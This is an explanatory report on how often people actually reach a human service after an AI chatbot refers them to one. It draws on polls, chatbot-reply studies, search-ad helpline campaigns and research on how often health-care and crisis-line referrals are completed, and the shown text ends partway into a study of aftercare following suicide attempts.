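# Do people follow through when an AI refers them to human help?

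## From a chatbot's suggestion to help received

When a user describes panic attacks or an eviction notice, AI chatbots such as ChatGPT often suggest seeing a doctor, looking for a therapist or ringing a helpline. Researchers have examined these suggestions closely, but far fewer have checked whether the user then speaks to anybody.

The question applies to everyday problems as well as emergencies. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a poll of 3,014 people for a network of free advice services, found that 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for advice or information on a problem such as money, benefits, housing or the law. Money trouble and low mood often occur together. Among people in the poll who had sought free, independent advice, 29% did so because the problem was affecting their mental health.

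### The steps in between

In an invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that he is two months behind on his rent, cannot pay his credit cards and has felt low for weeks. The chatbot gives him some budgeting tips and suggests calling a free debt advice line. Seven things have to happen before he gets any help from the advice line.

The chatbot has to recognise that the user needs an adviser and not just a budget. It then has to name a service, since "speak to a professional" leaves the user to find one. The user also has to be willing to make contact. AdviceUK asked people why they had not sought advice for at least one of their problems: 35% thought they could sort it out themselves, a quarter did not know where to turn, 21% were embarrassed, and 12% expected to be ineligible. A phone number helps people who did not know where to turn, but it does little for those who were embarrassed.

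A person who is willing to seek help still has to make contact, perhaps not until the line opens the next morning, and small obstacles matter at this point. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a phone number in a simulated crisis, and two of those three gave it as plain text, so the user would have had to enter it by hand.

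After a person contacts a debt advice service, someone has to answer, the service has to take the case on, and an adviser has to work on the debts. Among people in the AdviceUK poll who had sought advice, 19% had been unable to get through by phone, and 31% had at least one problem for which they got no help, waited over a month or were still waiting. AdviceUK also surveyed its member organisations, and 51% of the 188 that responded had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. Of the people who received advice, 74% said it had solved their problem, improved their situation or stopped it getting worse.

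These figures describe different groups of people, so multiplying them together would be meaningless. This table instead uses made-up percentages to show the arithmetic. In it, at most a quarter of the people who reach each step drop out there.

| Step | Share who pass it (invented) | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises the need | 80% | 800 |
| The reply names a service | 80% | 640 |
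| The person is willing to use it | 75% | 480 |
| The person tries to make contact | 75% | 360 |
| A human at the service answers | 80% | 288 |
| The service accepts the person | 75% | 216 |
| The person receives help | 75% | 162 |

The final share is the product of the seven step rates: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.162. At least 75% of the people who reach each step get through it, but about five in six of those who start do not receive help.

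The wording of the reply most directly affects the top two rows. If a developer perfected both, so that the chatbot recognised every need and named a service every time, the number helped would rise from 162 to about 253, and almost three quarters of the original thousand would still go without help. Even 253 is probably too high, because the steps are not independent. A chatbot that recommended a debt line whenever anyone mentioned money would score 100% on naming a service, but many of the extra suggestions would go to people with little interest in calling, so the share willing to call would fall.

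### Kinds of referral

The tenant got only a suggestion. UK advice workers call this signposting, which means telling a person about a service and leaving them to contact it. *Signposting or referral*, guidance for advisers from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), adds that advisers should give the client the organisation's contact details and explain what it offers. Signposting is the usual form of cold referral, in which the person gets a name, number or link and must make contact alone.

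In an assisted referral, the referrer does some of that work by booking the appointment, sending the person's details or starting the call, but does not make a live introduction. The *Practice note on signposting and referrals 2025* (2025), written for UK legal advisers, recommends something close to this. Depending on the circumstances, the original adviser should contact the new one, make the appointment and arrange a prompt transfer of the file, with the client's consent. The tenant would then no longer have to make the first contact himself at nine the next morning.

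In some situations, giving someone a phone number is not enough. *Supporting you in signposting customers*, from the UK's Money and Pensions Service, lists cases in which customer-facing staff may need to make a formal referral, including court action and debts that require immediate assistance. If the tenant had mentioned a court letter, a human call handler using that checklist would have had reason to contact the debt service for him.

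In a warm handoff, the referrer goes further and introduces the person to the receiving worker before leaving. The term began in customer service, according to AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and health care adopted it, often for a family doctor bringing in a mental health specialist. AHRQ's *Warm Handoffs Improve Patient Safety* defines it narrowly, as an in-person handoff between two members of the care team in front of the patient and family. *Warm hand-off scripts and procedures from primary care to behavioral health*, from PBGH, a US coalition of health care purchasers, gives sample wording. The doctor says that the patient seems to be under a lot of stress, mentions a colleague who specialises in such things, says it would help if the patient and colleague spoke today, and asks whether an introduction would be all right. If the patient agrees and the colleague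 is free, willingness, the attempt at contact and the answer all happen within a few minutes. For the tenant, a night and a phone queue separate these steps.

The word "referral" causes confusion here. CPAG uses it only for actively transferring a case to another agency, and under the practice note, a referral has taken place only when another representative takes over responsibility for the whole case. A chatbot that prints a phone number has not referred anyone by either standard. AI researchers use the word far more loosely and usually count a printed number as a referral.

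### Completed, out of how many?

First contact is the first exchange between the person and a human at the receiving service, so hearing a recorded menu or visiting the service's website does not count. Referral completion is the share of referred people who make first contact. It does not measure help received, since a person can reach an adviser and then learn that the service does not cover their area or has no appointments until spring.

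Completion rates are easy to misread because the same events produce very different percentages depending on the denominator. In the invented table, 288 people reach a human. That is 29% of the 1,000 people in need and 45% of the 640 who received the name of a service. If the advice line worked by appointment and all 360 people who try to make contact booked a slot, the rate among people booked would be 80%. All three figures are correct. A regulator interested in unmet need would want the 29% figure, while a service manager planning staffing around missed appointments would use the 80%.

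Completion rates are comparable only when they use the same denominator. Suppose a chatbot refers 640 users to a clinic, 360 of them book, and 288 attend. The clinic could report that 80% of booked patients attended, while the chatbot's developer could report that 45% of referred users reached a human. "People referred" also needs a definition. Counting a vague "consider talking to someone" as a referral increases the denominator and lowers the completion rate, even if nobody behaves differently.

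### Why researchers measure the reply

Most published figures on chatbots and referral give the share of replies that contain a referral (the second row of the table), not how many people went on to receive help. Studies of this kind go back at least to Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016), *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*. They put nine short statements, such as "I was raped" and "My head hurts", to the voice assistants on 68 phones, and scored whether each response recognised the concern, used respectful language and referred the user to help. A referral had to include a specific contact point, such as a phone number or a link. One assistant suggested seeking professional help if the problem was serious. The two reviewers at first disagreed about how to score this response, then agreed that it was not a referral because it gave no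 number.

In *Responses to addiction help-seeking from Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, and Bixby*, Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020) put 14 requests for help with quitting drugs, alcohol or tobacco to each of five assistants. Two of the 70 attempts produced a link to treatment or a referral service. Both links led to a smoking cessation app, so a user who followed them would not have reached a person.

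*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions* (Ayers, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, using 23 questions from the two earlier studies, each in a fresh session. Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and disagreed on only 2 of 92 labels. They judged 21 answers (91%) to be evidence-based, but only 5 (22%) named a specific resource such as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline or Alcoholics Anonymous. The answer on quitting smoking, typical of the rest, gave sound steps and suggested seeing a health care provider or counsellor, but did not mention a quitline.

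The 22% figure is uncertain, though. It comes from only 23 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 44%. It also depends on the mix of topics. Fourteen of the questions concerned addiction, with separate entries for "marijuana", "pot" and "weed", and ChatGPT named a resource for just two of those fourteen, compared with two of the three questions on violence. Giving each of the four topics equal weight would raise the overall figure to about 29%. The 23 questions also included "My foot hurts; can you help me?", for which a helpline would be an odd answer.

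Rating chatbot replies probably became common because it is easy to do. A researcher can save a reply, hide its source from the raters and repeat the test on next year's model. No one in distress has to take part. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) did not need informed consent because it had no human participants. Finding out whether the tenant reached the advice line would require his permission, a way to follow him after the chat, and probably the advice line's cooperation. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which scored 180 replies from six commercial models, recommends that later work look at "the actual outcomes rather than just the messages", but concedes that this would be hard to do in a crisis setting.

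Their scoring scheme has separate entries for encouraging the user to seek help and for naming a specific resource. Judd, Vaz and colleagues reused it in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025; published in conference proceedings in July 2026), a joint project of Sentio University, a US therapist-training institution, and UL Research Institutes. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor after another, among them a past suicide attempt, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. The therapists scored each reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before writing the next message. Nearly all of the 829 replies urged the client to reach out to someone, but only 41% named a specific resource.

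That 41% is a share of replies, not of people. Each conversation ran to seven turns, so a crisis line mentioned only once would count as one success and six failures, even though the client would still have the number. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research*, a summary of the study, also states that the study measured agreement with clinical guidelines, not effects on real users.

| Test | What the researchers put to the software | Replies or conversations with a specific resource |
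|---|---|---|
| Nobles and colleagues | 70 spoken requests for help with quitting, to five voice assistants | 2 of 70 (3%) |
| Ayers and colleagues | 23 typed health questions, to ChatGPT | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Brewster and colleagues | 75 conversations as an adolescent in crisis, with 25 chatbots | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Judd and colleagues | 829 messages from role-played clients at risk of suicide, to one open model | 41% |

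The studies used different prompts and products, so the trend down the last column isn't evidence of steady progress. In the OLMo study, the odds of a named resource were about 40 times higher after a client disclosed a past suicide attempt than after one expressed hopelessness. In the conversations that Brewster and colleagues ran, general assistants gave a specific referral 73% of the time and companion chatbots 11%, so the overall figure of 36% mostly reflects how many of each the researchers included. When every conversation opens with suicidal thoughts, the rate can approach 100%. In the audit reported in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), 99.7% of conversations had a referral in the first reply.

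Chatbots may well be improving. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the field, reports that they respond much better than earlier versions did to explicit statements about suicide in simulated conversations with young people. But that conclusion is based on comparing versions of the models, and combining percentages from unrelated tests cannot support it.

### When no referral is the right result

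A higher score for referring people to help is not always better. In the 2016 test, Siri responded to "My head hurts" and "My foot hurts" the same way it responded to "I am having a heart attack", by showing a button for calling emergency services. Miner and colleagues counted this failure to distinguish between them as a fault. Many people who ask a chatbot about a council tax bill need an explanation of the bill rather than a referral. Some of the 35% in the AdviceUK poll who thought they could sort out a problem themselves could presumably do so.

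People also turn referrals down for sensible reasons. A tenant may already have an adviser, or may have called the same line last month and waited an hour. Someone with a violent partner may not want a helpline's number in their call history. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, respondents were willing to receive help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services available to them. One respondent, frustrated that the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling.

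A person who considers the suggestion and declines it lowers the completion rate as much as one who calls four times and never gets an answer. A developer who wants to know which step to fix therefore has to record why each referral stopped.

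## What is known about AI users who reach human help

No published study appears to have tracked people after a general-purpose chatbot referred them to a service and counted how many made first contact. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on chatbots' replies and listed follow-up in real-world settings among the work still to do. Pollsters have asked AI users whether they later saw a professional, and researchers have collected accounts from people who turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Some counts of actual calls exist for search engines, which have shown people helpline numbers for much longer.

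### Polls of people who ask AI about their health

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. In the past year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. Of the 407 people who had asked about physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of the 234 who had asked about mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. Sampling error alone gives a range of 52% to 64% for physical health and 34% to 50% for mental health.

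The 42% is a share of everyone who asked an AI about mental health, whether or not the AI advised them to see someone, so it is not a referral completion rate. Suppose that 100 people ask, the AI refers 50 of them, and 42 of the 100 later see a professional. The poll result would be 42% regardless of which people the AI referred, but the completion rate would vary. It would be 84% if all 42 had been referred, 42% if half of them had been, and zero if all 42 already had a therapist and the AI referred only the others.

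The poll also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that using AI led anyone to see a doctor. In the same poll, 80% of all adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, so many of the AI users who followed up would presumably have done so anyway. Some already had a visit coming, since 28% of users said a major reason for asking AI was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. An AI's answer could matter more to the 41% who wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see anyone.

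"Followed up" is vague because it has no time limit. For mental health, it is also unclear who counts as a professional. KFF's main result refers to a mental health professional, but its breakdown by age refers to people who did not follow up with "a doctor or mental health professional". Someone who saw a family doctor about low mood might therefore count as having followed up in the age breakdown but not in the main result.

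That breakdown makes young adults look especially unlikely to follow up, partly because more of them use AI. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 28% had asked AI about their mental health, and 16% had asked and not followed up. This means about 57% of the young users did not follow up, almost the same as the 58% for users of all ages. For physical health, the same calculation gives about 58% for young users, against 42% overall.

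Poor access to care probably explains some of this. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for asking AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited the cost of seeing a provider. These users may already have tried to see a doctor before a chatbot told them to.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a larger survey of more than 5,500 US adults, conducted between October and December 2025. One of its questions comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Interviewers asked people whether they had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI had told them (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30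 days, 14% said yes.

The 14% figure relies on people's own guesses about what they would have done without AI. It includes both people who rightly stayed at home with a cold and people who ignored a lump. Another 22% of users said that AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, but this does not show whether they then saw anyone. The survey therefore cannot show whether AI reduces visits on balance. Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million adults, which seems inconsistent with their finding that a quarter of Americans have used AI for health information. If a quarter of roughly 265 million adults have done so, 14% of them is about 9 million.

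The survey suggests that most people use AI alongside a doctor. Of the recent users, 59% had used it to research on their own before a visit and 56% after one. More than half had asked about nutrition or exercise, where following up with a doctor would often be pointless. Questions like these partly explain a low follow-up rate among all users.

The Jed Foundation, a US mental health charity, and its research partners surveyed young people for *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026). The report found that 12% of those with mental health struggles had used generative AI for support. The lead researcher, Shums Alikhan of Surgo Health, told Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?* that 41% of these users did not report the AI encouraging them to get professional help. A third were using AI as a substitute for care and not following up with a professional.

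The Jed Foundation reports elsewhere that the whole sample was just over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, so there were very likely no more than 160 AI users, and the third was at most about 50 people. Alikhan also gives the two shares separately, so they don't show the completion rate, which is the share of young people encouraged by the AI who saw someone.

Young people who used AI as a substitute were two and a half times as likely to report not knowing that they could get professional help. Others named barriers that a chatbot's suggestion would not remove, such as cost, insurance, transport or a lack of support from their parents.

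### What people did after a crisis conversation

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, the study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, gives the most detail on what users did next. Ajmani and colleagues collected 53 written accounts from US adults, whom they recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America and paid $50 each. Respondents chose their most memorable instance of using AI in a crisis and described what led to it, what happened in the chat and what they did afterwards.

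After the chat, 22% used a coping skill the AI had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 16% went to sleep. Roughly 38% therefore turned to another person. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the AI had consistently referred them to one.

The 20% is about 11 of the 53 respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 33%. The 20% also includes people who returned to care they already had. For example, one respondent was calm enough after the chat to call their regular therapist in the morning. That is a good result, but a developer could not count it as a new contact with a service the AI had suggested.

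Ajmani and colleagues treat sleep as a lesser outcome than a coping skill or a conversation, but still as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That seems reasonable for this group, since only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts as the trigger. For 40%, the trigger was trouble with another person, such as a bereavement, an affair or a family fight, and some of them may have needed sleep more than a phone call.

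The researchers conclude that chatbot referrals do not lead people to use helplines, because no respondent mentioned calling one. Their sample is too small to support that conclusion. Even if the AI had referred all 53 people and the true contact rate were 5.5%, about one sample in twenty would include no calls. If it had referred only 20 of them, the same would be true at a contact rate of 14%. The answers were also free text, so respondents could have called a helpline without mentioning it.

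The reasons people gave for choosing AI are more informative than the zero. A third feared that other people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Another 32% had no professional or peer available at that moment, including some who had a regular therapist. More than half of the sample had never tried a helpline in any crisis. One respondent's only source of support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, and "talk to someone you trust" is poor advice for a person in that position.

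Sixteen mental health experts, six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities, gave interviews for the same study. They considered contact with other people essential, and several wanted a chatbot to guide users toward it gradually, for example by asking who they could go to tomorrow. The interviews are good evidence of what experts would try, but they cannot show whether users would then contact anyone.

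Respondents found the survey through a mental health charity, so they had probably already looked for help, and 79% were satisfied with the AI conversation they described. Both facts suggest that the survey overstates how many AI users go on to a person for help. People who had a bad experience and wanted to avoid the subject are unlikely to have spent 45 minutes writing about it. About 70% of respondents were 35 or younger, two thirds were women, and none were under 18.

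Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from various sources if they had suicidal thoughts. The study used a standard questionnaire with added items on chatbots and anonymous online sources. Participants said they would be less likely to seek help from chatbots than from friends, family or professionals.

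The intention to use a chatbot was correlated with the intention to use anonymous online sources, but not with the intention to seek help from either group of human sources. After Heo and colleagues adjusted for how inclined each person was to seek help in general, people who were more likely to turn to a chatbot were less likely to turn to friends and more likely to turn to a partner. They also tended to have worse anxiety.

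If chatbots simply replaced people, intentions to seek help from each should move in opposite directions, and if chatbots led users to people, those intentions should probably rise together. The study found neither pattern, but its 58 participants are too few to rule out either. In a sample that small, the type of correlation the researchers used has to reach about 0.18 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so they could easily have missed a weak link. The findings on partners and friends came from testing several sources of help one by one, which makes a chance result more likely. Above all, an intention is a proxy outcome, one that is easier to observe than the real result, and someone may sincerely intend to tell a friend but never do it.

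Larger surveys also find that most people still prefer humans. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 US adults, the vast majority said they would turn first to family or friends with a mental health concern, and 13% said they would turn to no one. How people use AI seems to vary by group. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that students used generative AI to complement other help, while a national group of adults used it as a substitute. A single completion rate for AI users would average these two groups together.

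### Helpline adverts in search results

Search engines are the closest earlier case, because a person types in a problem and the software shows a number to call. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on two advertising campaigns. The first ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. People who searched for suicide-related terms saw an advert for the national suicide hotline, and clicking on it opened a simple page with a link to the hotline. The second ran in Australia in March 2022 and led to a fuller website, with personal stories, calming activities and descriptions of what it is like to contact each support service.

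| | United States, 2019 | Australia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the advert appeared | 16,505 | 120,881 |
| Clicks | 664 (4.0%) | 6,227 (5.2%) |
| Outcome recorded | 101 calls to the hotline | 1,419 "conversions" |
| Outcome as a share of clicks | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| Outcome as a share of appearances | 0.61% | 1.17% |

The paper describes itself as a randomised trial, but the calls come from the US campaign, which was not randomised. In Australia, Google's software randomly sent people who had clicked on an advert to either a general page or one tailored to their age. That comparison tests the page and cannot show whether an advert leads to more calls than no advert. Unlike a trial on the online platform Koko, described below, neither campaign compared different ways of offering the helpline.

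The Australian figures are higher because of a broader definition of conversion, not because more people sought help. A conversion there could be a click on a "get help" button, a click on a link to call a service, a file download, or more than two minutes on the website. Only the US campaign counted calls, and its count does not show how many callers reached a counsellor.

Neither US call percentage is a share of people. A person who searched five times could account for five appearances of the advert, so the share of searchers who called was probably somewhat above 0.61%. Some callers might have rung without the advert. Google often shows its own helpline banner above the results for such searches, and Onie and colleagues could not tell when it had appeared.

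In Australia, people clicked on the advert in 6.3% of searches for help, such as "suicide help", but in only 3.5% of searches that expressed suicidal intent, such as "I want to die". Among those who clicked, 31% of people who had expressed intent went on to a conversion, compared with 22% of people who had typed a less direct term such as "feeling so alone". The less direct terms included "debt", so the tenant with rent arrears could have seen this advert too.

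Accounts of Google's banner seem to conflict. Onie and colleagues cite reports that it raised calls to the US hotline by 10% in certain instances, while *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites earlier research as showing that helpline notices in search results are largely ineffective. Both could be right, because if enough people see a banner, a hotline's calls can rise noticeably even if only a tiny fraction of them respond.

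At the 0.61% rate in the search figures, we would expect about a third of a call from 53 people. The crisis survey found no calls among 53 AI users, which is therefore not evidence that chatbots do worse than adverts. Chatbots could do better because they can respond to what the person has just written, while an advert is one line among many. But they could also do worse, because a user who feels heard in the chat has less reason to leave it.

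### What companies and helplines count

AI companies have published figures on how many users may be at risk and how often replies point them to help. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI also said that its tools failed to direct people to professional resources 9% of the time. Like the results of the chatbot tests, this figure measures replies.

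What happens after the other 91% of replies matters a great deal. If the 1.2 million people contacted a helpline at the 0.61% rate seen in the US advert campaign, about 7,300 would do so each week. At 15%, about 180,000 would.

As of December 2026, no AI company, helpline or directory provider appears to have published a figure for how often people follow through when an AI refers them to human help. That includes OpenAI, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and Crisis Text Line in the United States, and Samaritans and Shout in the UK.

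The way the services connect makes it hard to measure how many users reach human help. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT shows local helplines through a partnership with ThroughLine, which runs an international helpline directory, and that users can message a helpline with one click. OpenAI does not monitor or take part in the conversation that follows, and helpline staff cannot see the user's ChatGPT conversations. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* puts the company's reach at 178 countries. Its *Privacy Policy* states that it anonymises the little personal data it collects before storing it and does not track individual users of its directory, so it cannot follow a person from a chat to a conversation with a counsellor.

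There are good reasons for this separation. A person in crisis may call because the helpline does not know who they are, and few would want a technology company to keep a record of the call. The separation is less of a problem for self-referral chatbots on a health service's own website, because the same service runs the chat and receives the patient.

Helplines mostly measure whether they can cope with demand. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the agency in charge of 988 measures 988's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the average time to answer. None of these shows what prompted a person to call. The Idaho hotline, a member of the 988 network, told KISU (2026), a local radio station, that it was getting more reports of people relying on AI for crisis support, but gave no number.

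A helpline could ask callers how they found it, but they may not mention a chatbot unless asked about one. In RAND's survey of people aged 12 to 21, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and most of those users had told nobody.

Some people who contact a crisis line mention chatbots. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) examined comments about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations that people had with Crisis Text Line in 2025. The data leaves out people whom a chatbot referred but who never contacted the service. Also, a texter who mentions a chatbot may have come because it gave them the number or because it upset them.

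## How often people complete referrals made by health professionals

Researchers have been able to measure how often patients complete health care referrals for decades, because a doctor knows the patient's name and can find out later whether the visit took place. Their results are the obvious benchmark for referrals by a chatbot, but the completion rates range from about one in six to nine in ten, and much of the variation comes from how researchers counted.

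### One study found 83%, another 35%

Between 1997 and 1999, 133 primary care physicians in 30 US states spent 15 working days inviting every patient they referred to a specialist to join a study. Three months later, researchers asked the patients whether they had seen that type of specialist, and asked the physicians to answer the same question from medical records. Among the 776 patients for whom both answers were available, 83.0% said they had gone, and the physicians reported a visit for 79.2%.

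The totals are close, but the two sides often disagreed about individual patients. The study's published accuracy figures imply this breakdown:

| | Physician reported a visit | Physician reported no visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reported a visit | 551 | 93 | 644 |
| Patient reported no visit | 64 | 68 | 132 |
| Total | 615 | 161 | 776 |

Patients and physicians agreed in 619 cases, about 80%. Because both usually answered yes, they would have agreed about 69% of the time even if the physicians had given their 615 yeses at random. The kappa statistic measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Here it is (0.798 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) = 0.34, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When patients said they had not gone, their physicians believed they had about half the time.

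So the completion rate is uncertain even for these 776 people. It is 71% if a visit counts only when both sides report it, and 91% if either report is enough.

Among patients who did not see the specialist, 47.5% believed the health problem had resolved, 37.3% lacked time, and 26.5% disagreed with the physician that they needed a specialist (patients could give more than one reason). Nobody checked whether the physicians would have agreed that the problem had resolved. Patients who had asked for the referral themselves completed it 92.4% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the rest.

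*Closing the Referral Loop* (Patel, Schettini and colleagues, 2018) got a very different result from a year of electronic records at a large health system. Of 103,737 attempts to schedule a referral from its primary care network to 20 specialties, 36,072 (34.8%) led to a documented completed appointment.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Many of the referrals in the health system were never booked. Patel and colleagues found no appointment date for 38.9% of the scheduling attempts. Of the roughly 63,400 attempts with a date, 57% ended in a completed appointment. If the unbooked patients would have attended at the same rate as the others, the lack of bookings accounts for about 22 of the 48 percentage points between the two studies.

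In the earlier study, the physician's office booked the specialist appointment for 79% of referrals. Patients were more likely to go when the office booked for them, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Practices that book appointments may differ in other ways, so trials that vary how patients are referred are a better test of whether booking itself helps.

Another difference is that the earlier study counted patients and the later one counted scheduling attempts. If a clinic fails to book a patient on the first try and succeeds on the second, the records show a completion rate of 50%, while a survey of that patient shows 100%.

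The earlier sample was also favourable to completion. The physicians had volunteered, almost half of the patients had known their physician for at least five years, and only 3.7% were uninsured. Missing replies to the follow-up questionnaire probably did not distort the result much, since physicians reported a visit for 76% of the patients who did not reply and 80% of those who did.

Some of the visits missing from the health system's records may have taken place at other hospitals. Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024), which describes interviews with US physicians, reports that record systems often cannot share information across health systems, and that clinicians still rely on fax machines or on patients to carry the paperwork. The institute says that between a third and a half of referral loops stay open, but a loop can stay open even when the patient saw the specialist,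 because the specialist's report never came back.

The 34.8% is best read as a minimum for the share of attempts that led to a specialist visit, with the true figure higher by an unknown amount. Practical obstacles also played a part, since waits and distances differed significantly between completed and incomplete appointments, and completion was lower where waits were long.

The completion rate looks much higher when counting starts after an appointment is booked. In *Understanding the factors that affect the appropriateness of rheumatology referrals*, patients completed 70% of scheduled appointments. Another 13% were rescheduled, so some of those patients presumably came later, and only 4% were no-shows.

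### Callers to crisis lines

Crisis line counsellors are in a position much more like a chatbot's, because they usually talk to a stranger once and then suggest that the person seek continuing care elsewhere.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies. One, by Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, followed people who called US crisis lines in 2003 and 2004. Of 392 callers who had a mental health referral and completed a follow-up interview about two weeks later, 33.2% had kept or made an appointment. In a companion study of suicidal callers, the figure was 35% for new referrals. Both figures include people who had booked an appointment but not yet attended it.

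Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers whom counsellors at 16 US centres had referred for further help in 2006 and 2007. Of these callers, 376 had been suicidal and 278 had been in some other crisis. The interviews took place an average of 14 days after the call, and the researchers got the details of each referral from the counsellors instead of relying on the callers' memories.

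Overall, 41.9% of callers followed through with a referral, but the rate varied widely by type of service. It was 66.7% for referrals back to a current or previous mental health provider, 15.8% for referrals to a new one, 28% for another phone service and 24% for social services.

Of the 403 callers with a mental health referral, 35.0% used the service the counsellor had named and another 16.6% used a comparable one that the counsellor had not suggested, so just over half received some mental health care. Callers who were already in treatment when they rang were much more likely to use a mental health service afterwards than those who were not (76.7% compared with 26.1%).

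In the KFF poll, 42% of people who had asked an AI about their mental health later saw a professional. If AI users behaved like the Lifeline callers, a group with three in ten already in treatment would reach about 42% even if the AI influenced no one. This calculation is only an illustration, because the poll allowed more time than the Lifeline study's two weeks, but it shows how much a rate can depend on how many people already have a therapist.

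Gould and colleagues asked 141 callers why they had not used a mental health service, and the callers' reasons resembled those of the primary care patients. Just over half (53%) thought that the problem was not serious enough or that they could handle it without treatment. About a third (34%) cited money, and 31% distrusted services, had had a bad experience with them or feared stigma. Another 43 callers, 22% of everyone who had not used a service, were not asked because they could not remember receiving a referral. A chatbot may have an advantage here, because the service's name and number can stay in the chat for the user to find later.

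The callers who gave interviews were probably more engaged than average, which would make follow-through look more common than it was. The interviews cover 52.5% of the eligible callers whom counsellors recorded, because counsellors did not ask every eligible caller for permission, some callers refused, and others could not be reached. The short follow-up would make follow-through look less common, because it misses people who act later. In separate research on a school suicide-screening programme, 70% of students had followed through after two years, but only a quarter of those who sought treatment had done so within a month.

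The highest rates come from the US Veterans Crisis Line. Britton and colleagues, as described by Hoffberg and colleagues, matched records of calls from 2010 to the medical files of the veterans' health service. Within seven days of the referral, 91% of callers who had used that health service in the past five years came in for care, as did 71% of those who had not. The crisis line and the health service belong to the same government department, and nine in ten of the callers analyzed were existing patients, some of whom presumably had an appointment that week anyway. The analysis also covered only 64% of eligible referrals.

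Newer research on crisis lines has mostly examined outcomes other than whether callers completed referrals. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, of whom 49.1% remembered receiving a mental health referral. They asked whether the call had helped, whether it had stopped the caller from killing themselves, and whether suicidal thoughts had returned. Callers with a referral did no better on any of these measures than callers without one. The published outcomes do not include whether anyone reached a service, so this comparison cannot show whether reaching one helped.

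*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of phone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Most of these lines are anonymous, so researchers can rarely trace what callers do next.

### After emergency care for a suicide attempt

Emergency units refer most suicidal patients to outpatient care, but only 25% to 50% attend an appointment within a month of the attempt, according to the Swiss study *Multicomponent Intervention for Patients Admitted to an Emergency Unit for Suicide Attempt*.

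Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes*, distinguish between patients' willingness to go to a service and their arrival there. They studied patients who came to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital after a suicide attempt between 2023 and 2025. The hospital offered them case management, with four routine contacts and up to two more if needed, followed by a referral to a community mental health centre. The centre then told the hospital by fax whether the patient had registered.

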